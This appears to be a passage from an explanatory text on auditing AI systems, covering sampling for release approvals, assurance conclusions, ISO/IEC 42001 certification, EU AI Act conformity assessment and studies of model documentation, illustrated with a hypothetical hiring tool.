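A random sample is a suitable way to test the sign-off claim. The vendor's release log lists 400 updates for the year, including retrained models, changed weights and new filters for particular vacancies. The auditor draws 59 at random and finds that each has an approval dated before its release.

To see what this proves, imagine that 5% of all updates had no sign-off. Each random draw would have a 95% chance of landing on an approved update, and the chance that 59 draws in a row did so would be

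0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485,

or slightly under 5%. If more than 5% of updates lacked approval, a clean sample would be rarer still. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the updates lack a sign-off. Fifty-nine is the smallest sample that achieves this, since 0.95^58 is about 0.051. The 95% describes how reliable the method is: it would wrongly clear an employer with a 5% failure rate less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this employer's rate is below 5%.

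The formula assumes an endless list. With only 400 updates, the result is a little stronger, because 5% is 20 updates and the chance of missing all 20 is about 3.8%. But the sample can easily miss a smaller number of failures. If 12 of the 400 updates had gone out without approval, the sample would include none of them about one time in seven.

Now suppose that one of the 59 has no sign-off. The failure rate in the sample is only 1.7%, which sounds harmless. But if the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no more than one failure would be

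0.95^59 + 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^58 ≈ 0.20.

The auditor's confidence that fewer than 5% of updates lack approval has dropped from 95% to about 80%. At 95% confidence, the auditor can now conclude only that the rate is below about 7.8%.

An auditor who planned from the start to tolerate one failure would need to check 93 updates to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. An auditor who finds one failure in the first 59 and then checks 34 more reaches the same total, but gives the employer a second chance to pass. An employer with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this two-step test about 7.5% of the time, so the auditor cannot claim 95% confidence.

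The employer also said that a manager signed off *every* update, and one update without sign-off makes that claim false. The auditor can use the sampling calculation to estimate how widespread the problem might be, but still has to judge how much it matters. Under the standard, both the number of failures and their nature affect materiality. Readers would hardly care if the manager was ill and the update corrected a spelling mistake, but they might care a great deal if someone bypassed the manager to meet a deadline and the update lowered the scores of applicants with career gaps.

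All these figures depend on a complete list, a random selection and genuine records. The auditor should take the list of updates from the vendor's release log or, better, from the server that installs them, because an unapproved update is the one least likely to appear in the employer's own approval register. The calculation does not apply if the manager picks the files or the auditor takes the 59 most recent ones. If someone filled in 15 blank approvals the week before the audit, the auditor would get the same clean result and the same 95% confidence, but neither would be justified.

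Even if all three assumptions hold, the test shows only that approvals exist. A manager who clicks "approve" two seconds after each request would pass. The auditor could repeat some of the reviews to learn whether the manager examined the updates. The auditor would need a substantive test of the scores to learn whether the tool scores men and women alike.

### Forming the conclusion

If the evidence shows that the statement is right in all material respects, the auditor gives an unqualified conclusion, which ISAE 3000 calls "unmodified". Otherwise the type of conclusion depends on what went wrong and whether the problem is pervasive, meaning that it affects the statement broadly, makes up a substantial part of it, or is fundamental to understanding it.

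| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is wrong | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

A qualified conclusion contains the words "except for". The employer's auditor might conclude that the statement is fair except for updates in August, when a system failure destroyed the approval records. If the logs showed that recruiters had rejected half of all applications unopened, the auditor would probably give an adverse conclusion, which states that the employer's account is not fair. If the employer had deleted the logs for the whole year, the auditor would have to withdraw or issue a disclaimer, which gives no conclusion. The employer might also ask for a separate conclusion on each of its three claims, so that a failure in one does not obscure the others.

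A disclaimer means that the auditor cannot tell whether the recruiters read every application, not that they failed to. Not every obstacle leads to a disclaimer. If the approval log is gone but the manager's dated emails and the vendor's records provide equally good evidence, the auditor can use those and reach a conclusion as usual.

### Writing the report

A report under the standard must name the level of assurance, the criteria and the statement that the auditor examined. It sets out who was responsible for what, describes any significant limits on measurement, and confirms that the auditor followed the standard and its rules on ethics and quality control. It then summarises the work, gives the conclusion with reasons for any qualification, and ends with a signature, date and place. The summary of the work matters more in a limited assurance report, because "nothing came to our attention"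 means little to readers who do not know how thoroughly the auditor looked. Such a report must also state that the level of assurance is substantially lower.

Several rules guard against misleading presentation. The auditor keeps recommendations separate from the conclusion so that readers do not mistake a suggestion for a qualification of the conclusion. The auditor may issue a badge or symbol only if a written report is readily available with it. An "independently audited" logo on the vendor's website would need a link to a report that the rejected applicant could read.

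Brundage and colleagues want similar reports from their proposed audits of frontier AI companies, each with a standard structure and one of their four levels of assurance. They would let the company correct factual errors through a structured process, but not influence the conclusions. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full text, while the public might see a redacted version.

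### Following up

Under ISAE 3000, auditors have no duty to carry out further tests after the report, but they must respond appropriately if they learn of a fact that might have changed it. A conclusion about a process covers only the period examined, and the auditor offers no view on whether the process will keep working.

AI systems can change the week after an audit, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Major events such as a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest. The employer's audit might then lapse, at least in part, when the vendor replaces the ranking model.

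Someone also has to check whether the employer fixes what the auditor found. The engagement letter can provide for this check, or next year's audit can include it. The check takes time. If the employer responds to the missing sign-off by blocking any release that lacks one, the auditor can confirm at once that the block exists, but at 400 updates a year must wait almost eight weeks for 59 new updates to test.

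### An early version for AI

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) was the main early attempt to fit these stages to AI development. It presents an internal audit framework, based on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance, that a company's own auditors could apply before launch. All the authors except Raji worked at Google. The framework is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

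| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose, similar systems and the company's principles | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify who builds the system, interview them, and start listing possible failures | Stakeholder map, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development team has produced the expected documents | Checklist, with the team's model cards and datasheets |
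| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the gravest risks | Test results, ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on remedies | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report |

The list of failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a method in which safety engineers assess how a design could fail, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. The design history file, which comes from the medical device industry, collects the documents from every stage so that someone can later reconstruct the important decisions.

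Raji and colleagues illustrate the framework with an invented consultancy and its two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth may fail autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for photographs is less usual. The datasheet then shows that 77.8% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger. The consultancy could go ahead after retraining the model on more varied images and making the smile trigger optional. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a missed case can end in a child's death and a false alarm can separate a family. The audit may lead the consultancy to stall or cancel this project.

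Unlike ISAE 3000, the framework includes a social impact assessment in the audit. It also uses the company's own AI principles as the criteria, which Raji and colleagues accept are often vague. They note that engineers will ask how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be, but leave the threshold for others to develop. Without a threshold, auditors can rank risks and recommend changes, but they have no firm basis for concluding that the system passed. The framework also lets auditors write missing documents and draft the remediation plan with the engineers. This is useful before a launch, but if the same people later gave assurance on the result, it would create a self-review threat under the accountants' code.

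An audit before launch can prevent harm, but Raji and colleagues acknowledge that an internal audit can turn into reputation management. Internal auditors also report mainly to colleagues. A rejected applicant, for example, would not normally see the summary report and could not tell whether management had softened it. Later frameworks, such as the one from Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, are for assessors outside the development team.

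An outside auditor can still use the work of internal auditors. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to consider the internal team's competence, whether its position in the organisation protects its objectivity, how systematically it works, and whether the particular work is adequate for the purpose. If the employer's internal auditors had already tested 59 sign-offs, the outside firm might redraw part of the sample and compare the answers. It would also want to know whether those auditors report to the board or to the manager who signs off the updates.

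## Management-system standards and what certification shows

The accountant's report on the employer covers one statement about one year, whereas certification covers a whole management system and usually lasts three years. A management system is an organisation's policies, roles, procedures and reviews for a subject such as quality, information security or AI risk. An auditor examines the system, and if it conforms to a published standard, the certifier issues a certificate, with shorter visits during its term.

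### How governance leaves evidence

An auditor needs more to examine than an organisation's promise to take AI risk seriously. The audit can start once the organisation has named a responsible person, written down a procedure and begun to keep records of what happens under it.

| Process | Record it leaves | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Named roles | Job descriptions, delegated powers | Whether the person named knows of the duty and could stop a release |
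| Policy | Approved and dated text | Whether staff work from the current version |
| Risk register | Risks with owners, ratings and planned measures | Whether anyone updated it after the last serious complaint |
| Release approval | Test results and sign-off for each version | Whether every version in use has both |
| Incident procedure | Incident log, investigation, correction | Whether complaints in the inbox also appear in the log |
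| Internal audit | Audit plan, findings | Whether managers acted on the findings |
| Management review | Minutes, decisions | Whether senior managers saw the bad results |

Suppose an applicant complains to the vendor that the screening tool ignored a foreign degree. The complaint should appear in the incident log, lead someone to reconsider the risk register's entry on foreign qualifications, and perhaps result in a new version of the model with its own tests and approval. An auditor can follow the complaint through these records. If the trail ends at the incident log, the auditor has found a failure without needing to know how the model works.

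### The AI standard

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system and applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so both the vendor and the employer could seek a certificate.

The main requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 follow the same order as those of ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO 14001 (environment). The organisation defines the scope of its system and the outside parties whose needs matter. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff assess risks, decide how to treat them, and carry out the plan with adequate resources and training. The organisation then monitors the results, audits itself at planned intervals, reports to a management review and corrects what went wrong.

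An annex adds 38 controls under nine headings, including data quality, the life cycle of AI systems, information for users and suppliers. The organisation compares its risk treatment with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it has adopted and its reasons for leaving out any others. An employer that only buys AI tools might exclude some controls on model development.

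ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an AI system impact assessment. The organisation must assess a system's possible consequences for individuals, groups and society, document the result, and take it into account when assessing risks. It must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. The certification auditor can use the document as evidence when checking whether the organisation completed the assessment before launch, whether it covers the current version of the system, and whether the promised safeguards exist. The auditor does not have to establish that the predicted consequences were right.

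The standard sets no limit on how far men's and women's scores may differ. The organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the law and its stated policy. One vendor might accept an average gap of two points and another a gap of six. Both could be certified if they measured the gap, kept to their own limits and reviewed them as planned.

### The certification audit

Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents, confirms the scope and checks whether the organisation is ready for stage 2, including whether it has planned and carried out internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and samples records to check whether people follow the system and whether it works. At the vendor, the auditor would confirm in stage 1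 that a release procedure exists and check in stage 2 whether engineers used it for the sampled releases.

A serious failure, called a major nonconformity, blocks the certificate until the organisation corrects it and the certifier verifies the correction. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certifier then returns at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit of part of the system, and carries out a fuller recertification audit before the three years end. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or narrow its scope.

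The certifier also has to be competent and impartial, so it cannot, for example, sell the client consultancy on the same management system. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check certifiers by examining their files and accompanying their auditors on visits. Unaccredited certifiers can also issue certificates, and a buyer who does not look for the accreditation mark may not notice the difference.

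ISO/IEC 42006 now supplements the general rules for certifiers with rules specific to AI. BSI, the British standards body, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that the market is new and certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria. The supplement (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers conflicts of interest, general and specialised technical knowledge, and the use of outside experts. One annex sets mandatory rules on audit time, and a second gives worked examples. These rules matter because the client chooses and pays the certifier, and a certifier that needs only two days for an audit can undercut one that needs six. The supplement appeared in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates came from auditors who had no common international rules on AI competence.

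### What the certificate covers

A certificate covers a management system within a declared scope. If the vendor's certificate reads "development of customer-service chatbots, Dublin office", it does not cover a ranking model that another team builds in Kraków, although the website may show the same logo for both. The employer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability before relying on the certificate.

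Even within the scope, the auditor samples. Under a common rule from the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies, a certifier auditing an organisation with many similar sites visits at least the square root of their number in the first audit, and about 0.6 times the square root at each surveillance audit. If the employer has 25 recruitment offices, that means five offices in the first year and three in the next. Suppose that recruiters in five of the 25 offices routinely reject applications unread. If the auditor picked five offices at random, the chance of visiting none of the bad ones would be

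(20/25) × (19/24) × (18/23) × (17/22) × (16/21) ≈ 0.29.

Certifiers choose some sites by judgement, which may make them more likely to visit an office with problems, and they also examine the head office. But an auditor who visits such an office still has to pick the files that show the problems.

The certificate does not establish that a particular model is safe or fair. The auditor may look at test results to see whether the organisation followed its procedure, but usually has no reason to repeat the tests. A certificate does not state a level of assurance or summarise the tests, as an assurance report under ISAE 3000 must, and the public seldom sees the audit report behind it. Mökander (2023) warns in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that without a shared understanding of such audits, the claim that a system "has been audited" is hard to verify. An accredited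 certificate with a clear scope is easier to verify than most such claims, provided the reader does not mistake it for a test of the product.

### The EU's quality-management duty

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this voluntary practice into law. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 17, the provider of a high-risk system, here the vendor, must have a documented quality management system that covers design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, serious incident reporting, record-keeping, and the responsibilities of management and staff. The employer, as the "deployer", has other duties, such as human oversight.

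Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. The Act has two main routes. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Under the second route, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for further tests, and it carries out periodic audits afterwards.

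| Type of high-risk system | Route | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and most other listed uses | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | Provider's choice if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or official specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the law on that product, with or without a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

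The vendor of the screening tool will therefore assess itself, which auditors call a first-party check. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that biometric systems are the only systems on the list of sensitive uses that currently involve notified bodies. According to the Act's preamble, third-party assessment should stay limited in this initial phase because professional certifiers have more experience with product safety. Authorities can still investigate the vendor afterwards, and a breach of its duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives the vendor a reason to assess itself honestly, but a rejected applicant has no independent assessment to rely on.

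Independent assessment of a quality system can miss fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel until inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that assessed the company's quality system, made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but did not examine the implants or the company's business records. A simple substantive test, comparing silicone purchases with the number of implants sold, might have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that the medical device rules of the time imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits or to examine devices or business records, although notified bodies had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's later medical device regulation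 requires unannounced audits.

### Late standards and later dates

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but the Commission explains in its request for the AI standards that a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, once the EU's Official Journal has published its reference. An authority that disagrees then has to show why.

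The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus gives delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities as a reason for moving both dates. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

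EN 18286, the first of a broader suite of standards for the Act, sets out a quality management system under Article 17. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes it as translating legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A maker of biometric systems that follows only EN 18286 cannot choose self-assessment, because that choice depends on standards for the technical requirements, such as accuracy and data quality. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so a certificate for it does not bring the legal presumption, although much of the same evidence may be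 useful for both standards.

Who writes these standards matters because they will largely determine what compliance means in practice. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, helped draft EN 18286. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more open.

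The amendments also changed the quality-management duty. A provider must still reach the required level of protection, but the effort should be proportionate to its size. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may meet some elements in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for the smallest firms. The Commission has yet to specify these elements in guidelines.

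The rule on existing systems may matter more for the screening tool. If the vendor puts it on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes. The vendor releases hundreds of updates a year, including retrained models, and would benefit from classifying none of them as a significant design change. An auditor asked to confirm the tool's legal status would need to see how the vendor classifies its updates.

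### Whether certified firms perform better

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term studies of its effects, but researchers have studied ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 for decades. These standards cover other subjects, but the certification process is much the same. The main difficulty is that firms choose whether to seek a certificate. If well-run firms apply more often, certified firms will look better than the rest even if certification changes nothing.

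In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel matched Californian firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 companies. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors had faster growth in sales, employment and wages. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching removes only the differences that the researchers could measure, so a new and more capable manager might still account for both the certificate and the growth.

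Growth can also come from the certificate's effect on customers. In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American manufacturing sites over 11 years. Sites grew faster after certification, but operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about their suppliers. Buyers evidently took the certificate as a sign of quality. This is reasonable if good suppliers find it easier to get certified, but it does not mean that certification made the suppliers better.

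Pollution is closer to the kind of harm that AI auditors care about, because it falls largely on outsiders. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,000 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act. Those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after the researchers controlled for past emissions, past compliance and the decision to join. The standard sets no emission limits, so this is some of the better evidence that a process standard can improve results. However, the facilities were already subject to a law with government inspectors and measured emissions, and few AI systems are under comparable supervision.

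Olivier Boiral studied nine certified organisations in Canada from the inside for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007). He found that much of the activity was ceremonial, with documents that satisfied auditors but had little connection to daily work. Researchers call this gap between formal structure and practice "decoupling". The study shows that certified organisations can pass their audits despite decoupling, though nine cases are too few to show how common it is.

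*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), by Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, helps to reconcile these results. It found that certified facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. An average for all certified firms therefore combines two different groups, and a buyer cannot tell from the certificate which group a firm belongs to. An earlier survey of certified Chinese firms by Christmann and Glen Taylor, *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), found that firms took implementation more seriously when their customers monitored them and when they expected customers to penalise failures. If the same holds for AI, a vendor may implement a standard more thoroughly when an employer asks for its release records than when the employer only files a copy of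 the certificate.

### Power's objection

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accountancy scholar Michael Power, gives the best-known explanation of why organisations like those Boiral visited can pass audits. As organisations grew, Power observed, auditors could no longer check much of the work itself, so they checked the systems managers use to control it, which Power calls the "control of control". An auditor of a hospital or a university examines whether it has a procedure for monitoring quality, which is easier than judging the treatment or the teaching. Organisations respond by producing whatever an auditor can check. The audit then becomes what Power's subtitle calls a ritual of verification, which mainly provides reassurance.

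Power describes two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling, a compliance department keeps the auditors satisfied while everyone else works as before. An example at the hypothetical employer would be a manager who approves each update within two seconds. In "colonisation", the audit changes the work, often for the worse. This could happen if recruiters, knowing that the software records each opening, clicked through 300 applications in an afternoon to satisfy the rule and had less time to read the promising ones. Accreditation does not remove the problem, since the accreditation body examines the certifier, which examines the vendor's internal audits, and each may rely largely on the records of the one below. Power also argues that audit failures tend to produce calls for more auditing, so the practice can expand without much evidence that it works.

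Mökander accepts Power's description but draws the more favourable conclusion that regular, transparent procedures can create trust between parties with competing interests, even if no audit removes every risk. On its own this is a weak reply, because trust in a badly run vendor does not help applicants. Mökander gives a better reply in discussing safety auditing. Most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than broken components, so an auditor who tests only the technology will miss many of the causes. Mökander also reports that food safety audits have reduced incidents without eliminating them.

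The strongest argument for process audits is that AI systems keep changing. A test of the ranking model in March is evidence only about the March version. Outsiders can't test all 400 updates a year, so an applicant in October depends on whether the vendor tests each version before release. Only evidence about the process can support a conclusion about versions that no outsider has examined. Defenders can also cite the emissions study and the better results of organizations that implement management systems thoroughly, which would be hard to explain if these systems were only a formality.

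Power's objection still applies to an auditor who checks only the records. Aravind and Christmann's results support both sides, since management systems seem to help where people use them, but certification does not reliably show where that is. A certification auditor could narrow the gap between certification and actual use by repeating some of the release reviews, as an assurance auditor might, instead of only confirming that someone signed them off.

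## Studies of the documents that developers produce

An auditor who wants to repeat a release review needs the documents it was based on: a description of the data, the test results and a record of what changed. Most regulatory audits of AI systems use documentation as their main evidence, according to *PASTA* (2026), a paper on checking systems against several laws at once. Researchers have examined tens of thousands of these documents, but mostly to count what they contain.

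### The main records

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, inspired by nutrition labels on food and datasheets for electronic components. Developers now also write several related records.

| Record | Usual contents | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Origin, selection and labelling of a dataset | Whether the data includes applicants like the employer's |
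| Model card | A model's intended use, test results and limitations | Whether the employer uses the model as intended |
| System card | The whole product, including safeguards and connected tools | Whether the tests covered the product or only the model inside it |
| Risk assessment | Possible harms, ratings and planned measures | Whether anyone carried out the measures |
| Evaluation report | Test data, method, settings and results | Whether a second test gives the same results |
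| Change record | What changed in each version, when and why | Whether the tested version is the one in use |

The EU AI Act combines most of these records in a technical file. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up the file before selling the system and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include the origin of the training data, the system's accuracy for particular groups, changes during its lifetime, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". An auditor could use the file to find out who signed a test report and when, which is seldom possible with a model card. However, the file is for national authorities and notified bodies, and Article 11 does not entitle the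 employer or a rejected applicant to a copy.

### Four questions about a document

Researchers can ask whether a document exists, whether it is complete, whether it is true, and whether a reader can trace its claims to a source. A document can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The vendor of the screening tool might fill in every section of a card but report the wrong error rate. Or it might report the correct rate, but outsiders couldn't trace it because the test files are on the laptop of an engineer who has left.

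A researcher can judge whether a document is complete by reading it. Checking whether its claims are true requires the system and suitable test data, and tracing a claim to its source requires the developer's internal records. Few outsiders have either, so most studies assess only completeness.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, often with a model card on the front page. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on the site as of October 2022 and found 32,111 cards. Models with cards made up about 43% of the total but accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

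The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. They found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in only 15.4%. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were fuller, with 39% covering limitations and 47% covering evaluation. Even a completed section may not reflect much thought. Only 639 cards discussed environmental impact, and in 542 of them the text matched a template that model-building software inserts automatically.

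Later studies give quite different figures for evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) found evaluation numbers in 73% of cards for the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models in October 2026. These differences are not good evidence of a trend, because Liang and colleagues looked for a section in every card on the site, while the later studies looked for content in much smaller samples. A card with one accuracy figure under the heading "Results" might count as complete in one study and incomplete in another.

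Documentation of bias and training data remains weak. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which developers disclosed the training datasets for 14% of the models and gave information on bias for 18%. An employer choosing a model from the site to rank job applicants would usually find out what the model does, but not whose CVs it was trained on.

### Indexes of companies and agents

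The developers of the best-known models publish longer documents, and two research projects track these documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Most of its 100 indicators record whether a company discloses something, such as the energy it used to train its main model. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

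The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall, since the 2025 edition had new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the top three.

Scores also depend on how much work a company puts into the index. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies wrote their own transparency reports and the research team compiled the other six. The companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. A company can earn the point for energy use by publishing a figure, which the scorers do not check against its metered electricity use.

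*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. It has 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, and the researchers found no public information for 227 of them. Most of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a system card of their own. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found plenty of information on what agents can do and little on safety.

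Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They write "none found" where they found no public information and use "none" only when absence is confirmed, because a company may run safety tests and keep the results private. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern private disclosure. If that continues, studies of public documents will cover less of what developers disclose to regulators and large customers.

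### Comparing documents with systems

In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) both checked model cards and ran the models. They chose 500 popular Hugging Face models that classify a text as positive, neutral or negative. Four annotators checked 39 elements of every model card and found that 96% of the cards had nothing on bias, risks and limitations. About 60% gave no performance score. Of the models with usable scores, around 88% did worse in the researchers' tests than their cards reported.

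The paper concludes that 88% of model authors overstate performance, but its method cannot establish this. Almost no card identified the test data, so the researchers substituted other datasets from similar fields. A model could score 0.9 on film reviews and 0.6 on tweets without its card overstating anything. The same problem affects their test on 1,000 Reddit comments, where the models averaged 0.41 on a common accuracy measure, against 0.74 on their cards. The comparison does show that a published score is a poor guide to performance on new data, which is what a buyer cares about. Fuller cards were little help in choosing a model, since the correlation between completeness and performance was never above 0.23.

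*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models, grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to run the test again, such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary at random. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had published results, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

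For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with. Where different organisations had published the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. This does not necessarily mean that any of the scores were wrong, because the organisations may have used different settings and the threshold makes no allowance for chance.

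Chance matters a good deal in small tests. Suppose that the screening tool has a true error rate of 10% for both men and women, and an auditor tests it on 500 new applications from each. About 95% of the time, the measured gap would lie within

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 500) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points, of zero. The auditor could not tell a fair tool from one with a gap of two points. With 10,000 applications from each sex, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points. To check a published error rate, then, an auditor needs the exact version of the model, its settings, the definition of an error, and enough suitable data with reliable answers. Doing this for a single model may take more work than reading hundreds of cards.

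### One claim followed to its source

The vendor's model card contains the claim that the screening tool "was tested on 20,000 past applications with equal error rates". The auditor first asks for the evaluation report. According to the report, experienced recruiters had judged which of the 20,000 applicants were suitable, and the test counted an error whenever the tool disagreed. It gives these figures:

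| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 2,800 | 1,200 |
| Suitable, but the tool gave a low score | 280 (10%) | 480 (40%) |
| Unsuitable, but the tool gave a high score | 1,120 (10%) | 120 (2.5%) |
| All errors | 1,400 (10%) | 600 (10%) |

The claim on the card is true, but the tool overlooks suitable women four times as often as suitable men. The overall error rates for women and men match only because the tool also gives fewer undeserved high scores to women. Liang and colleagues noticed that model cards tend to report results for the whole test set, which can hide errors of this kind.

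The auditor next checks where the 20,000 test applications came from and whether the vendor had also trained the tool on some of them, which would have made the test too easy. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied adequately disclosed such overlap. The auditor also asks how the recruiters made their judgements, because if they favoured men, a tool that copied them would look accurate.

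The auditor may not be able to trace the evidence further if the vendor has deleted the applications to comply with privacy law or refuses to share them. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes that developers with closed data should at least document the test procedure, the origin of the data, the access restrictions and the uncertainty in each group's results. With that information, the auditor could judge how much to trust the claim but could not confirm the figures.

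The auditor then compares the version in the report with the version on the employer's server. At 400 updates a year, a three-month-old report is about 100 updates behind. The auditor needs the change record to see whether any of those updates altered the scoring enough to require a new test.

The approval comes last and should identify both the version and the report. If the vendor's manager approved the release on 3 March and the report is dated 10 March, the manager cannot have relied on the finished report. The dates are useful only if nobody could change them later, and preventing such changes requires separate safeguards.

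A gap in the document trail is most likely between the vendor and the employer. Under the EU AI Act, the employer receives instructions for use, which must be complete, correct and clear, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. They must state the expected level of accuracy and, "when appropriate", the performance for specific groups. They do not have to include test logs or reports, so the employer's manager may sign off an update after reading only the vendor's summary.

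The vendor cannot see what the employer does with the tool. The vendor's test did not cover the program that extracts text from applicants' files or the setting that hides everyone who scores below 50. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar problem in software that lets businesses build their own agents, where the provider cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model.

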